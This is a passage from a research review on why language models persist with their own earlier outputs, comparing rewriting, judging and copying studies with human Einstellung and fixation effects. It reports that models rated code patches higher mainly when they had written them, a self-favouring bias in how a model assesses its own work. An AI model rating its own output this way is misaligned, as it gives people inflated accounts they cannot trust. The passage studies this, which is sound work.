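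The results for labels are mixed. One sentence about authorship removed the effect in Kumaran and colleagues' study but made almost no difference in Khullar and colleagues'. Results for fresh sessions are also mixed, because the studies measured different behaviour. GPT-5 rated its patches accurately in a new context, while Verma's small models kept copying a failed program that was no longer in their own turn. Models may keep to their earlier work for different reasons when they judge it and when they rewrite it.

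Models treat work they didn't write differently depending on whether they are copying it or judging it. Agents followed moves that Wan and colleagues had written, and models repeated failed calls that Gumaan had constructed. Continuation and imitation both predict this copying. But models rated patches higher mostly when they had really written them. None of the five explanations predicts this unless the model also recognises its own style or finds it familiar.

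Paraphrasing the earlier output could separate the explanations best, because continuation and imitation depend on the form of the text, while the others depend on its meaning or source. So far, the evidence comes from summaries rather than paraphrases. Huang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". With its old reply in context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. In the paper's main tests, models often answered better with one-sentence summaries of their earlier replies than with the full replies.

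A summary removes most of the content along with the wording, though. The replies in the main test also came from recorded conversations, so the model under test may not have written them. A stricter test would change an old program's names and structure but keep its length and behaviour, including its bug. If the model kept the bug as often as in the original, copying the form couldn't be the main cause.

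### Human parallels

People also stay with familiar solutions. In the Einstellung effect, someone who has solved several problems with one method keeps using it on a problem that has an easier solution. In a related effect, fixation, people rely on a familiar idea when trying to think of new ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which product developers who saw existing products came up with fewer and less original ideas. It compares the way one idea brings another to mind with the way a language model predicts each token from the ones before it.

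Models and people behave similarly here, but that doesn't show a shared cause. According to the same paper, experts are especially prone to fixation because their knowledge makes their view of a problem more stable. A model's tendency to keep to a visible answer can disappear when a researcher deletes one line of text, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. Sinha and colleagues also note that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas the models they tested got worse.

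Studies that borrow the human terms don't always test the same thing either. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) uses puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*, where the misleading clues come from the puzzle's author and not from the model's earlier work. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gave three models worked examples of mathematical problems, which improved accuracy without changing the number of steps. The paper treats the models' need for more than one step as a sign of a mental set, the habit behind the Einstellung effect. But a model might need several steps because it calculates by writing them out.
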